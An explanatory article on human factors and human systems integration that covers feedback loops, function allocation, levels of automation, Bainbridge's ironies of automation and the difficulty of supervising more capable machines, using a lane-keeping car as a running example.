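# Joint cognition and cooperative automation: how human factors and human systems integration respond to machine cognition

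## What are human factors, human systems integration and machine cognition?

Human factors, or ergonomics, is the study and design of the fit between people, their tools and their work. It covers subjects from the height of a workbench to the layout of a cockpit and, increasingly, machines that do part of the thinking. Human systems integration (HSI) is a younger and broader practice that treats people, technology, organisation and environment as one system and designs for that system's whole life. Both disciplines developed when people could outperform a machine at almost everything outside its one job. That is no longer a safe assumption, so both now have to work out what a person contributes when the machine performs better.

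Most of the terms apply, for example, to a car with a lane-keeping system. A camera picks up the lane markings, a computer works out how far the car has drifted from the middle of the lane, and a motor turns the steering wheel to bring it back. The driver keeps hold of the wheel, chooses the route and deals with whatever else is on the road.

### From one driver to the whole traffic system

Human factors is both a science and a profession, according to the International Ergonomics Association (IEA) definition adopted by its American counterpart, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), and given in HFES's *Other Definitions of Human Factors and Ergonomics*. The science studies how people interact with the other elements of a system, and the profession applies the results to design to improve human well-being and overall system performance. The IEA's *Core Competencies in Human Factors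 and Ergonomics* (2021), which sets out the knowledge and skills of the profession, describes the science in the same words as HFES.

The IEA's definition covers both well-being and performance, while a shorter one in the HFES collection, by Dempsey, Wogalter and Hancock, mentions only human performance. A lane-keeping system that stops the car drifting but leaves its driver tense and bored would succeed by the shorter definition but only partly succeed by the IEA's. A human factors specialist would therefore ask how hard the motor should push, whether the driver can overrule it by hand, and whether the driver can tell at a glance that the system is on.

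Those questions all concern one person at one interface, while HSI takes a wider view. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, illustrate the difference with wooden throwing spears from Schöningen in Germany, which are about 300,000 years old. Human factors is carving a spear to suit the person who throws it, and HSI is fitting the spear into a hunting party so that several people together can bring down a horse or an elephant.

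In *From Human Systems Integration to Human Systems Migration*, Flemisch, Ianniello and colleagues (2026) model driving with the driver and the automation in the middle, other road users around them, and the larger traffic system beyond. This wider view shows hazards that a study of one driver in one car would probably miss. The authors expect the move to high automation to take at least two decades, with cars of very different abilities sharing the road in the meantime. The same function may also react differently in cars from different manufacturers. A driver who moves from radar-based cruise control to a camera-based system may discover the change in heavy rain, and a driver who goes back to a simpler car may lack a braking assistant they had come to rely on.

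HSI began in the US Department of Defense. According to Schwartz, Handley and colleagues in *Human Systems Integration*, it arose because most projects centred on the technology and left the human side to training, so the armed forces got equipment that was hard to use, hard to maintain and expensive to staff. The US Army responded in 1986 with MANPRINT, a programme that made manpower, training, safety and similar concerns part of buying equipment. In this scheme, human factors engineering is one of seven domains and deals mainly with the interface.

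The distinction between human factors and HSI is less sharp than that suggests. A 1993 definition of human factors from the US Federal Aviation Administration, also in the HFES collection, already includes procedures, training, staffing and personnel management. Part of what HSI adds is the requirement that someone on the systems engineering team bring all these concerns together, starting early in the project.

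### Human-centred design plus systems engineering

In *Human-Systems Integration*, a lecture for the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), Guy André Boy (2018) describes HSI as human-centred design plus systems engineering. Boy is an engineer with long experience of Airbus cockpits. Systems engineering takes a product from the customer's needs through requirements, design and manufacture to disposal. Human-centred design starts from what people will do with the product and tests prototypes with them from the beginning.

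Boy describes the history as a change in what designers know about users and when they know it. In the early decades of human factors, specialists watched people work with finished systems and then corrected what they could. Human–computer interaction brought task analysis into the design stage from about the 1980s, and HSI tries to bring in activity as well. Boy uses "task" to mean what is prescribed and "activity" to mean what people actually do.

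Simulation lets designers observe an activity before the product exists, which was mostly impossible for a long time. Boy (2014), in *From automation to tangible interactive objects*, gives the example of the Falcon 7X, a business jet that its makers designed on computers and "flew" in simulation before they built any hardware.

The same article defines automation as a transfer of cognitive functions from people to machines. A cognitive function has a role, a context in which it is valid, and the resources it needs. In the lane-keeping system, the role is to hold the car between the markings, the context is a road with markings that a camera can detect, and the resources are the camera, the computer and the motor. But the transfer also gives people new jobs that nobody assigned. Once the motor steers, the driver has to notice when the paint has worn away or roadworks have left two sets of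 lines. Boy calls such jobs emergent functions, and argues that designers can discover them only by having people use a working simulation. Specialists who join a project at the end can do little more than write manuals and procedures to work around its flaws.

In Boy's model, technology, organisations and people have to fit together. Other versions give more weight to the environment. Lacson (2024), in *HSI Whats In It For Me*, reproduces an INCOSE figure that places the three inside an environment, and INCOSE's working group, in its published definition, asks engineers to consider systems in their operational context. A model of a lane-keeping system should include the environment, because the system's performance depends on road paint and weather.

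Boy supports his account with experience more than experiment. He draws on 35 years of work in aviation, spaceflight and control rooms, but does not compare projects run his way with projects run otherwise. His argument also rests partly on accident cases. *Systemic Cognition* (2025) treats the Boeing 737 Max as a failure of HSI. The company chose a cheaper way to fit larger engines, a single failure in measuring the aircraft's angle to the airflow could move the stabiliser too far, and crews lacked suitable training. The case does show technology, organisation and people failing together, but the diagnosis was made with hindsight, and a second sensor, which is ordinary safety engineering, might have removed much of the danger.

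### Supervisory control and machine cognition

A weak lane-keeping system makes small corrections while the driver steers, whereas a strong one does the steering while the driver sets the speed and destination and watches the road. The strong form is an example of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a machine runs the inner loop, here the fast cycle of measuring the car's position and correcting it. Engineers often place such arrangements on a scale of levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic operation.

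Supervising is the easier job until something goes wrong. *Unifying Human Centered Design and Systems Engineering for Human Systems Integration* describes operators of highly automated systems who have little to do in normal conditions, so they do nothing or do something else. When an unexpected event comes, they have little time to regain control. Flemisch and colleagues, in their chapter on human control, recount that Tesla sold a function called "Autopilot" that needed the driver's full attention for the whole journey, and that a driver died while using it. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian with a safety driver on board, and the investigation centred on complacency. Both drivers were expected to supervise the automation, but it is unclear whether anyone could have done that well for hours at a time.

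Machine cognition is perception, judgment, planning or learning by a machine, whatever the method and whether or not the machine is conscious. *Systemic Cognition* uses a dictionary definition of cognition as the states and processes involved in knowing, including perception and judgment, and notes that modern cars already perceive their surroundings, learn from experience, anticipate events and act to reach goals. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) uses the phrase more narrowly, for AI agents with capabilities modelled on human cognition, and pairs it with human oversight.

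In the broad sense, even some simple devices have machine cognition. A lane-keeping system has a little, because it perceives markings and judges distances, and one could argue that a thermostat does too. For design, the exact boundary matters much less than how much of the perceiving and judging the machine does, and how well it does so compared with the person working with it.

### When the machine is the stronger performer

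For most of the history of automation, people compared well with machines. Ralph Teetor's 1945 cruise control could hold a speed, but the driver could do that and everything else. Boy's 2014 article attributes this to classical automatic control's reliance on precise mathematical models that work only in closed settings and over short times. The machine was steadier than a person in those settings, but the person took over outside them and did better. When the Google Car was still a prospect, Boy and Narkevicius could still describe engineered systems as following procedures, and people as uniquely good at induction (drawing a general rule from cases) and abduction (guessing the best explanation).

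Recent results make that division hard to defend. In July 2025, the best score by an AI system on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* from the technology outlet QbitAI. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because the first comes from the original 50 problems and the second from a corrected set of 43. Faulty problems could have lowered the earlier score, but they are very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

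Some studies compare AI systems directly with people instead of scoring them on a benchmark. Hackenburg and colleagues, in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets software check every step. The company warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so people still have to read them.

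In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction. Yet Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. This is OpenAI's own measurement, and it covers only successful tasks. People contributed to those successes, but this doesn't prove that they were better at the work, since a person may step in to supply a missing goal or a permission.

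Supervisory control assumes that the supervisor can recognise a mistake and has the skill to correct it. Both assumptions become doubtful when the machine is more capable. The lane-keeping system is an easy case because the driver can see the car leaving its lane and knows how to steer it back. A mathematician checking a long proof from a stronger system may have no comparably easy way to spot a mistake.

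### Four responses

Researchers have proposed several ways of designing for this situation. Four of them recur.

| Response | What is designed | What problem it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint cognition | The person and the machine as one unit that pursues goals and keeps control of a situation | Parts that work well separately can fail together |
| Cooperative automation | The way a machine coordinates its actions with a person on the same task | Person and machine can work against each other, or hand over badly |
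| Cooperative AI | AI systems that can find and keep mutually beneficial arrangements with people and other agents | Capable agents with different goals can end up with results that are bad for all of them |
| Reversible symbiosis | A close, lasting partnership in which the person can still do the task without the machine | Long reliance can wear away the skill that the person needs when the machine fails |

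The responses come from different research communities. Joint cognition comes from cognitive systems engineering, particularly the work of Erik Hollnagel and David Woods. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) summarizes their idea as co-agency, which means that the analyst considers human and machine together instead of starting with two separate things and a link between them. *HC-HAII* applies the same idea to AI as collaboration between two cognitive agents, but keeps the human in the leading role.

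Cooperative automation comes from the engineering of vehicles, aircraft and control rooms. In *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) list about ten labels for closely related ideas, including shared control, collaborative control and adaptive automation, and complain that the field lacks agreed definitions. Cooperative AI grew out of artificial intelligence research and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It covers cooperation between people and machines, and also between programs that deal only with one another.

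Reversible symbiosis, which borrows from biology, is the least tested of the four. Flemisch and Baltzer (2022), in *Are Rider-Horse or Centaurs intelligent Human Systems Integration?*, contrast a rider, who can dismount and walk, with a centaur, whose human and horse parts cannot live apart. They present the idea as a first sketch and support it with examples, such as navigation systems that can erode people's ability to find their own way.

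Joint cognition, cooperative automation, cooperative AI and reversibility overlap, and a single lane-keeping system can fall under all four. An analyst of joint cognition would study how safely the car and driver drive together. An engineer of cooperative automation would tune the force on the steering wheel, and a researcher in cooperative AI might ask how the car should merge when other drivers want the same gap. Someone worried about reversibility would switch the system off after a few years and see how well the driver manages without it.

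## How does a feedback loop describe a person and a machine working together?

A driver and a lane-keeping system steer in much the same way, by detecting drift and correcting it. In this feedback loop, an agent compares what it perceives with a reference value (the state to reach or keep), acts on the difference and perceives the result. The description fits both people and machines, so researchers can draw both in one diagram and study what happens when they steer together.

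The idea goes back to a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, they applied the same analysis of purposeful behaviour to servomechanisms (motors that correct their own position), organisms and deliberate human action. Wiener, a mathematician, then built on this analysis to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

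### Building the loop

In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener starts with two patients who have healthy muscles but cannot organise their movements. The first has a damaged spinal cord and can no longer sense where his legs are, so he watches them as he walks and falls over if blindfolded. He has lost most of the perception that the feedback loop needs. The second has an injured cerebellum. When he reaches for a cigarette, his hand swings past it, then past it again on the way back, until it only swings back and forth. He still has the perception he needs, but his corrections are out of proportion to the error.

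A thermostat has all the parts of a feedback loop in their simplest form. The thermometer supplies the perception, the dial setting is the reference value, the thermostat compares the two, and the heater acts on the difference. Engineers call this negative feedback because the action opposes the departure from the setting. Feedback matters even when a person is in charge. In Wiener's example of a railway signal tower, a signalman who pulls a lever can't assume that the switch has moved, since the switch may be frozen. Each switch and signal therefore sends its actual position back to the tower.

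The difficult part of the design, as Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, explains, is the calculation that turns an error into a correction. The simplest rule, used here only as an illustration, corrects a fixed share of the error at every step:

x_next = x + k(r − x)

Here x is the position, r is the reference value and k is the gain, or the strength of the correction. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − k. A gain of 0.5 halves the error each time, and a gain of 1 removes it in one step. Between 1 and 2, the agent overshoots, but the swings shrink. Above 2, the swings grow, as they do for the patient with the cigarette.

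Delay makes this worse. If the agent acts on a reading that is one step old, any gain above 1 produces growing swings, so the delay halves the strongest correction the agent can safely make. Wiener derives similar limits for continuous systems. A low gain avoids these swings but corrects the error more slowly.

Feedback is worth this trouble because the designer doesn't need to know the machinery exactly. Suppose the loop gain (the factor by which a signal grows in one trip round the loop) is 9. By Wiener's formula, a 10% change in the motor's strength then changes the result by only about 1%.

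### Nested loops, learning and enough responses

Some tasks need more than one loop. Wiener's example is a ship that steers by gyrocompass. If the course error sets the speed at which the rudder turns, no amount of feedback will steady the ship. Engineers solve this by adding a second loop inside the first, which compares the rudder's angle with the course error and keeps the two in proportion. Similarly, someone picking up a glass attends only to how far the hand still has to go, while postural loops keep the muscles ready.

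Feedback loops can also learn. A duck hunter needs a model of how ducks fly to aim at the place where the duck will be. Flemisch and colleagues trace this idea to the 1961 edition of Wiener's book, where he described machines that use what they perceive both to act and to improve their internal model. One of Wiener's examples is a driver on an icy road who gives the steering wheel a series of small, quick impulses, too weak to cause a skid but strong enough to let the driver feel how slippery the surface is.

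Even a well-tuned loop fails if it lacks the right response. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, put this into a theorem, the law of requisite variety. Imagine nine possible disturbances and a controller with three responses, and assume that no response gives the same result against two different disturbances. However cleverly the controller chooses, at least three different results will occur, because nine divided by three is three. To hold the result constant, it would need nine responses. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry from the Principia Cybernetica project, gives the general form, with each variety V measured as a logarithm:

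V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

The variety of results, E, can't fall below the variety of disturbances, D, minus both the variety of responses, R, and the variety absorbed by passive buffering, K. A car's suspension provides some of this buffering by smoothing out small bumps before anyone has to react.

The law of requisite variety gives one reason to keep a person in the loop. A lane-keeping motor can turn the wheel left or right, but it can't respond to a police officer waving traffic onto the verge, as the driver can. The law sets only a minimum, however. A controller with enough responses may still pick the wrong one, and two agents with many responses between them may cancel out each other's actions.

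### Two good controllers can make a bad pair

Now let a person and a machine correct the same position at the same time. The following numbers are again an illustration and come from no experiment. The person has gain k_h and target r_h, the machine has gain k_m and target r_m, and each step adds both corrections:

x_next = x + k_h(r_h − x) + k_m(r_m − x)

Suppose the driver wants the car at position 0, perhaps to leave room for a cyclist, while the lane-keeping system steers for position 1. The driver's gain is 0.2 and the machine's is 0.6. Starting from 0, the car moves to 0.6, then 0.72, then 0.744, and settles at 0.75, the average of the two targets weighted by the gains. There the driver pushes towards 0 with a strength of 0.15 (0.2 times 0.75), and the machine pushes towards 1 with the same strength (0.6 times 0.25).

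The car looks steady from outside, but neither agent has reached its target, and the driver has to keep pushing to hold the car where it is. The driver can move the car closer to their target by pushing harder. With a driver gain of 0.6, the car settles at 0.5, but each side now pushes with 0.3, twice as much as before.

A shared target doesn't guarantee success either. If both agents have the same target and a gain of 1.2 each, either of them alone multiplies the error by −0.2 at every step, so an error of 1 becomes −0.2, then 0.04, and soon vanishes. Together they have a gain of 2.4 and multiply the error by −1.4 at every step. An error of 1 then becomes −1.4, then 1.96, then −2.74, and keeps growing until the car leaves the road.

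Each agent's rule is sensible when it works alone, and the fault appears only when both try to correct the whole error. If each halved its gain to 0.6, the pair would settle as fast as either does alone at its current gain, but each would need to know that the other was acting and roughly how strongly. A manufacturer could therefore test the lane-keeping system on an empty track, test drivers in a car without it, pass both, and still sell a dangerous combination.

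Real cars are more forgiving than this because drivers notice the resistance and usually adapt, and engineers limit the motor's force. Setting that limit is part of the larger problem of sharing steering torque between driver and machine. Still, the arithmetic shows that success in separate tests does not guarantee that the driver and machine will work well together.

### The Integrated Information Processing model

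This arithmetic needs one number for the position and one for each target. Much of the work that people do with AI systems has no such numbers. For example, there is no obvious scale for how good an opening paragraph is or how suitable a job candidate is. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, keep the loop but describe its parts in words. Their model divides a shared task into input, reference and output, describes what the person and the machine contribute to each, and names a quality that shows how well the two contributions fit.

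| Part of the loop | The person's contribution | The machine's contribution | Quality of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Human information, such as context, intentions and interpretations | Machine data, such as sensor readings, logs and records | Input adequacy: between them they have enough sufficiently correct information for the task |
| Reference | A cognitive frame of priorities, expectations and methods | An algorithm that encodes objectives and procedures | Reference consonance: the objectives and methods of one do not contradict those of the other |
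| Output | Capabilities, such as forming hypotheses, choosing and acting | Functionalities, such as making recommendations or carrying out a step | Output operativity: both can act in a way that benefits the task |

The two kinds of input have different names because a machine can pass on a raw sensor reading, whereas a person usually passes on their interpretation of a sensation. Schrills and Franke also chose "consonance" over "alignment" because the two references need not be identical. A traveller may have an arrival time in mind while the route planner minimises the length of the trip, and the two can still work together well.

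Each quality has its own small corrective loop. For example, people have a preferred level of input adequacy. When they sense the actual level is too low, they add information or ask for it, then judge again.

One of Schrills and Franke's examples is a recruiter who works with software that reads CVs and collects public profiles. The recruiter knows how much a candidate's latest project mattered and the team's unwritten expectations. Input adequacy is high when both sets of information are available and valid. It drops if the software overlooks contract jobs or the recruiter hasn't seen the latest work sample. Reference consonance fails if the recruiter wants a fair selection but the software has learned a bias from its training data that lowers women's chances. The recruiter could then try to have the algorithm changed.

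Schrills and Franke's remarks on a writing assistant suggest how the output would work in their hiring case, which they do not carry that far. A writer can't act on an assistant's output if it is only "style: 0.62", but can choose between two alternative introductions. Similarly, a recruiter would get less help from only a score for each applicant than from a clear account of how the two best candidates differ, with the option of inviting either to an interview.

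Schrills and Franke present the model as a conceptual framework and design heuristic, "not as a fully validated predictive theory". They leave open whether the three qualities are independent, whether they predict behaviour better than established measures such as trust, and how to measure them reliably.

Schrills and Franke's support so far comes from reinterpreting existing studies. Covid exposure apps, for example, calculated risk from Bluetooth signal strength, the length of the contact and an estimate of infectiousness. Users often also considered whether people had worn masks and whether they had met indoors, which the app left out. Schrills and Franke interpret this as users making up for poor input adequacy. Their interpretation is plausible, but they made it after the fact, and a different label might fit as well. A user who reasons about masks may distrust the app's formula, which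 would be a problem of reference consonance.

Some of the model's predictions are also nearly true by definition. For instance, Schrills and Franke expect that an interface where users can see and correct the machine's information will raise input adequacy. Researchers can test this only if they measure adequacy separately from the feature that is supposed to improve it.

The model is more useful for predicting one of the two failures in the car illustration than the other. When the driver wants 0 and the machine steers for 1, reference consonance is clearly poor, and a designer who used the model would probably catch the problem. The failure is harder to catch when both agents have position information and share a target but their gains are excessive. One could call the result poor output operativity, but the model has no term for gain or delay, so the designer would have little warning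 before the swings began.

### Paired decision loops

Flemisch and colleagues pay more attention to timing. As part of a larger "bow-tie" model of human control, they draw on the loop of John Boyd, a former fighter pilot and military consultant, who divided action into four stages. The agent observes by gathering information and orients by judging it in light of experience, heritage and culture. It then decides by choosing one of several hypotheses, and acts to test it.

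People can divide one such loop between them. In the "hunter-killer" mode of a battle tank, the commander searches for the next target and selects it, while the gunner concentrates on hitting it. For a person and a machine, Flemisch and colleagues draw two complete loops side by side. They name the stages differently in each loop to remind readers that the two agents work by different processes, possibly at different speeds and with different biases. How closely the loops must be synchronized depends on how much each agent relies on what the other is doing.

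Speed also matters in the car illustration. If the targets are again 0 and 1 and the gains are unchanged, but the machine makes three corrections after every one by the driver, the car ends each round at about 0.99, almost exactly at the machine's target. The faster agent has more influence even though each of its corrections is no stronger than before. This problem becomes severe when machines act too fast for people to follow.

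Flemisch and colleagues place a common work space between the two loops. In a car, it consists of a display and the steering wheel. The driver and the automation can use it to detect that they are interfering with each other, settle who does what, and hand over a task if necessary. Both also need "know-how-to-cooperate", a skill separate from the ability to drive. The second pair in the illustration lacked this skill, since each agent could steer but neither allowed for the other.

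Flemisch and colleagues recommend the paired loops as a way to think about how problems might arise in a team. They do not report an experiment showing that designers find more problems with the diagram than without it.

### What do loops leave out?

Dubberly, Haque and Pangaro observe in *Interactions* magazine that the feedback-loop model of interaction does not specify the nature of the system or the human. This makes the model general, but critics think it leaves out too much about the person.

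In *Reclaiming human machine nature*, Fass (2014) objects from within human systems integration that cybernetics and cognitive science have reduced the human to a disembodied processor of information and left the body to physical ergonomics. His examples are astronauts and intensive care patients. A patient on a ventilator is connected to the machine through the lungs, and they exchange air as well as information. Fass argues that a design theory has to explain how biological and physical systems fit together, which a list of cognitive functions can't do.

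Yet his own alternative is also a loop, made of perception, decision, action and control, with emotions that influence all four. He therefore objects mostly to what researchers put into the loop, and he offers no data showing that his version leads to better designs. Schrills and Franke partly address emotion by building on psychological theories in which feelings signal how well a person is closing the gap between the actual state and the desired one. This approach gives frustration a place in the loop but is much less useful for describing physical fatigue.

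Another difficulty is that the person and the machine may find different meanings in the same situation. In the car illustration, both agents read the same x, but on a real road the system may register two white lines while the driver sees a ball roll out between parked cars and expects a child to follow it. Second-order cybernetics, which Heinz von Foerster and others developed, addresses this by including the observer in the description. What someone perceives depends on what they already know, so there is no neutral reading of the situation for both agents to share. Flemisch and colleagues see a parallel in Boyd's orientation stage, where experience and culture shape judgment. In Schrills and Franke's model, the person's input is already an interpretation. Both models therefore allow for meaning, but neither explains how a person arrives at an interpretation.

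Contested goals are harder to fit into a feedback loop. Flemisch and colleagues accept that "good" and "bad" depend on the reference values of whoever is in control, and that other stakeholders may have different ones. In the hiring case, if the recruiter and the software are both biased against women, their reference consonance is excellent. The applicants would object, but they have no reference value in the loop. Schrills and Franke say the model could in principle include more people and systems, but they admit that questions of hierarchy and role would make it fuzzier. Second-order cybernetics raises the question of who drew the loop and chose its goal, but it has no procedure for settling the dispute.

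Values also change, sometimes because of the work. A loop theorist can add a higher loop that adjusts the lower loop's reference value, but then something has to set the higher loop's reference value. Flemisch and colleagues add that people can often judge only in hindsight whether it was right to act or to hold back, so the standard may become clear only after the loop has run.

Suppose the driver who wanted position 0 comes to accept position 1. The driver stops pushing against the machine, and reference consonance rises. Schrills and Franke's corrective loop allows for this, since a person can close a gap by changing either their own stance or the machine. But the equation gives the same result whether the driver has learned that the machine was right or has grown tired of fighting it. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to ask the driver, or switch the system off and see where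 the driver steers.

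## Why not give each task to whichever does it better?

A designer could stop a driver and a motor from working against each other by letting only one of them steer. Human factors specialists call this kind of decision "function allocation", and the obvious rule is to give each task to whichever agent does it better. According to HFES, engineering psychologists work back from the system's goal to the functions needed to reach it, then predict whether a person or a machine would perform each one more reliably and economically.

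### Fitts's list

The classic version of the rule comes from a research plan for air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), which compared people with the machines of the time.

| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
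| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including computing |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Measurements supported some of these entries. The eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night, and disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling an aircraft by its instruments. Fitts and colleagues admitted that other claims were little better than informed opinion. They also warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do later.

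*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list as a scientific theory that explains how engineers divide work. Engineers automate mainly to gain precision, power, speed or lower cost, so the theory predicts that machines will get the routine work and people will keep diagnosis and planning. De Winter and Dodou find this pattern in aviation, robotics and driving. More elaborate methods include more variables but usually apply to fewer situations. For example, one method calculates a driver's workload from age, speed and road curvature to time the messages on a display, but it doesn't help engineers decide whether the driver or the car should steer.

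The list is much less stable than this defence suggests, because machines improve and people mostly don't. By 1962, Fitts himself argued that once psychologists understand how a person performs a function, engineers can in principle build a machine that performs it as well or better. Under the list, people would then keep only the functions that nobody yet understands. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list includes human abilities that no mechanical description captures, such as inductive reasoning. But they also mention that machine learning has brought inductive reasoning to computers, which weakens their reply.

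### Ten levels and four stages

A person and a machine can share a single decision, whereas Fitts's list assigns each function to one or the other. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied people who control underwater vehicles remotely. Their ten levels of automation, simplified here, became the best-known scale in the field.

| Level | What the computer does |
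|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
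| 10 | Acts without regard to the person |

A lane-keeping system that corrects the steering and then shows a light on the dashboard is at about level 7. But a system can have a different level at each stage of its work. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The lane-keeping system has a high level at all four. A lane-departure warning has the same high level at the first two but leaves the choice and the steering to the driver.

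Parasuraman and his colleagues proposed that designers use the stages to decide what to automate, judging each design first by its effects on the person rather than by whether the person or the machine is more capable. These effects include changes in mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), complacency and loss of skill. Designers then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be.

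The division of tasks can also change during the work. *Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) includes this approach, called adaptive automation, in its history of the field. In one early experiment, by Chu and Rouse, the computer took over decisions once one other task was waiting if the operator was steering by hand, or once three were waiting if an autopilot was steering.

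The strongest case for allocation is that designers should compare people and machines stage by stage, predict how each division of work affects the person, and adjust that division as conditions change.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argues that automating a process can make the human part of it harder. She describes a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. These usually include watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

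Operators need practice to take over from automation. In studies of process control, experienced operators moved a plant's output to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners made it oscillate around the target. The sense of how much to adjust the controls, and when, fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. The operator also needs more skill than usual during a takeover, because something has probably gone wrong with the process.

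Taking over from automation also requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing. An operator responding to a sudden failure doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments to argue that monitoring is harder than it looks. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens. An alarm can take over, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

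Bainbridge's most serious point concerns a computer that makes better decisions than the person monitoring it. The computer may weigh more variables than the operator can, and faster, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if engineers installed the computer because human judgment was inadequate, that judgment is a poor test of the computer's decisions. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

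The practice problem gets worse as automation becomes more reliable, because operators get less experience when the system fails less often. The most successful automation may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have had the same practice. How quickly such skills fade in real jobs has to be measured.

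Fitts and colleagues had anticipated much of this, although later readers mostly remembered their list. They called monitoring one of the worst kinds of work for keeping someone alert, and warned that pilots who relied on an autopilot might lose their manual skill. They proposed that machines monitor people instead. For example, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

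Automation can still do more good than harm, despite the ironies. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator. She also suggests remedies, such as a short period of manual control in each shift, simulator practice and automatic shutdown where stopping is safe. These help with practice and sudden failures, but they help much less when someone has to judge a machine that is better at the task.

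### Is poor feedback the real problem?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that inadequate feedback, not automation itself, caused the trouble. He gave the example of a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it no longer could, and the crew then had to recover a falling aircraft. Norman compared the autopilot with a human co-pilot, who would probably have mentioned early on that the plane kept pulling to one side.

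A car with a slowly deflating tyre poses the same problem. The lane-keeping motor pushes a little harder every minute to keep the car in the middle of the lane, so the driver doesn't notice anything wrong until the motor reaches its limit. A display of how hard the motor was working would give the driver time to prepare. Bainbridge had similarly written that automatic control can camouflage a failure, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

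Norman's proposal deals well with this camouflage. Better feedback could also help a driver whose attention has wandered, if it is noticeable enough and does not come so often that the driver learns to ignore it. But it would do little to restore a skill the driver no longer practises.

### What happens when automation fails?

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the takeover problem in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions by applying stored rules. They varied how much control participants had, then made the expert system fail. Participants who had been out of the loop took longer to decide and had poorer situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because those participants had gone from actively working with information to passively receiving it. The result supports designs in which the person keeps making some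 of the decisions.

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that with more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people did worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. This suggests that replacing a lane-departure warning with a lane-keeping system is riskier than giving the warning a better camera. Researchers later named the pattern the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

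In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the pattern applies outside the laboratory. Only four of the 18 studies had participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning compared these four with their own experiment on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. They used a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the outcome always rises with the degree of automation. For routine performance, the correlation was 1 in a study of airline pilots, about −0.8 in a study of military personnel, and 0 in the other three. The nuclear operators' situation awareness improved with more automation, contrary to the usual expectation.

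This seriously challenges the claim that more automation reliably improves routine work, but it is much weaker evidence about failures. Only one of the five studies, with air traffic controllers, has a figure for how well people did after returning to manual control. That figure is 0, but one result can't show that experts are immune. The method is also coarse. A study that compares only a few degrees of automation can easily give a correlation of exactly 0 or 1, and a small study may miss a real effect.

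Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues made related objections in 2020, after Jamieson and Skraaning published the nuclear experiment in full. They argued that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect because of its type of automation, its measure of situation awareness and perhaps its low statistical power. They also thought the operators' own ratings partly supported the effect. After this exchange, the trade-off remains fairly well supported for simple laboratory tasks and mostly untested for experts at work.

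### The Uber crash and the unsafe valley

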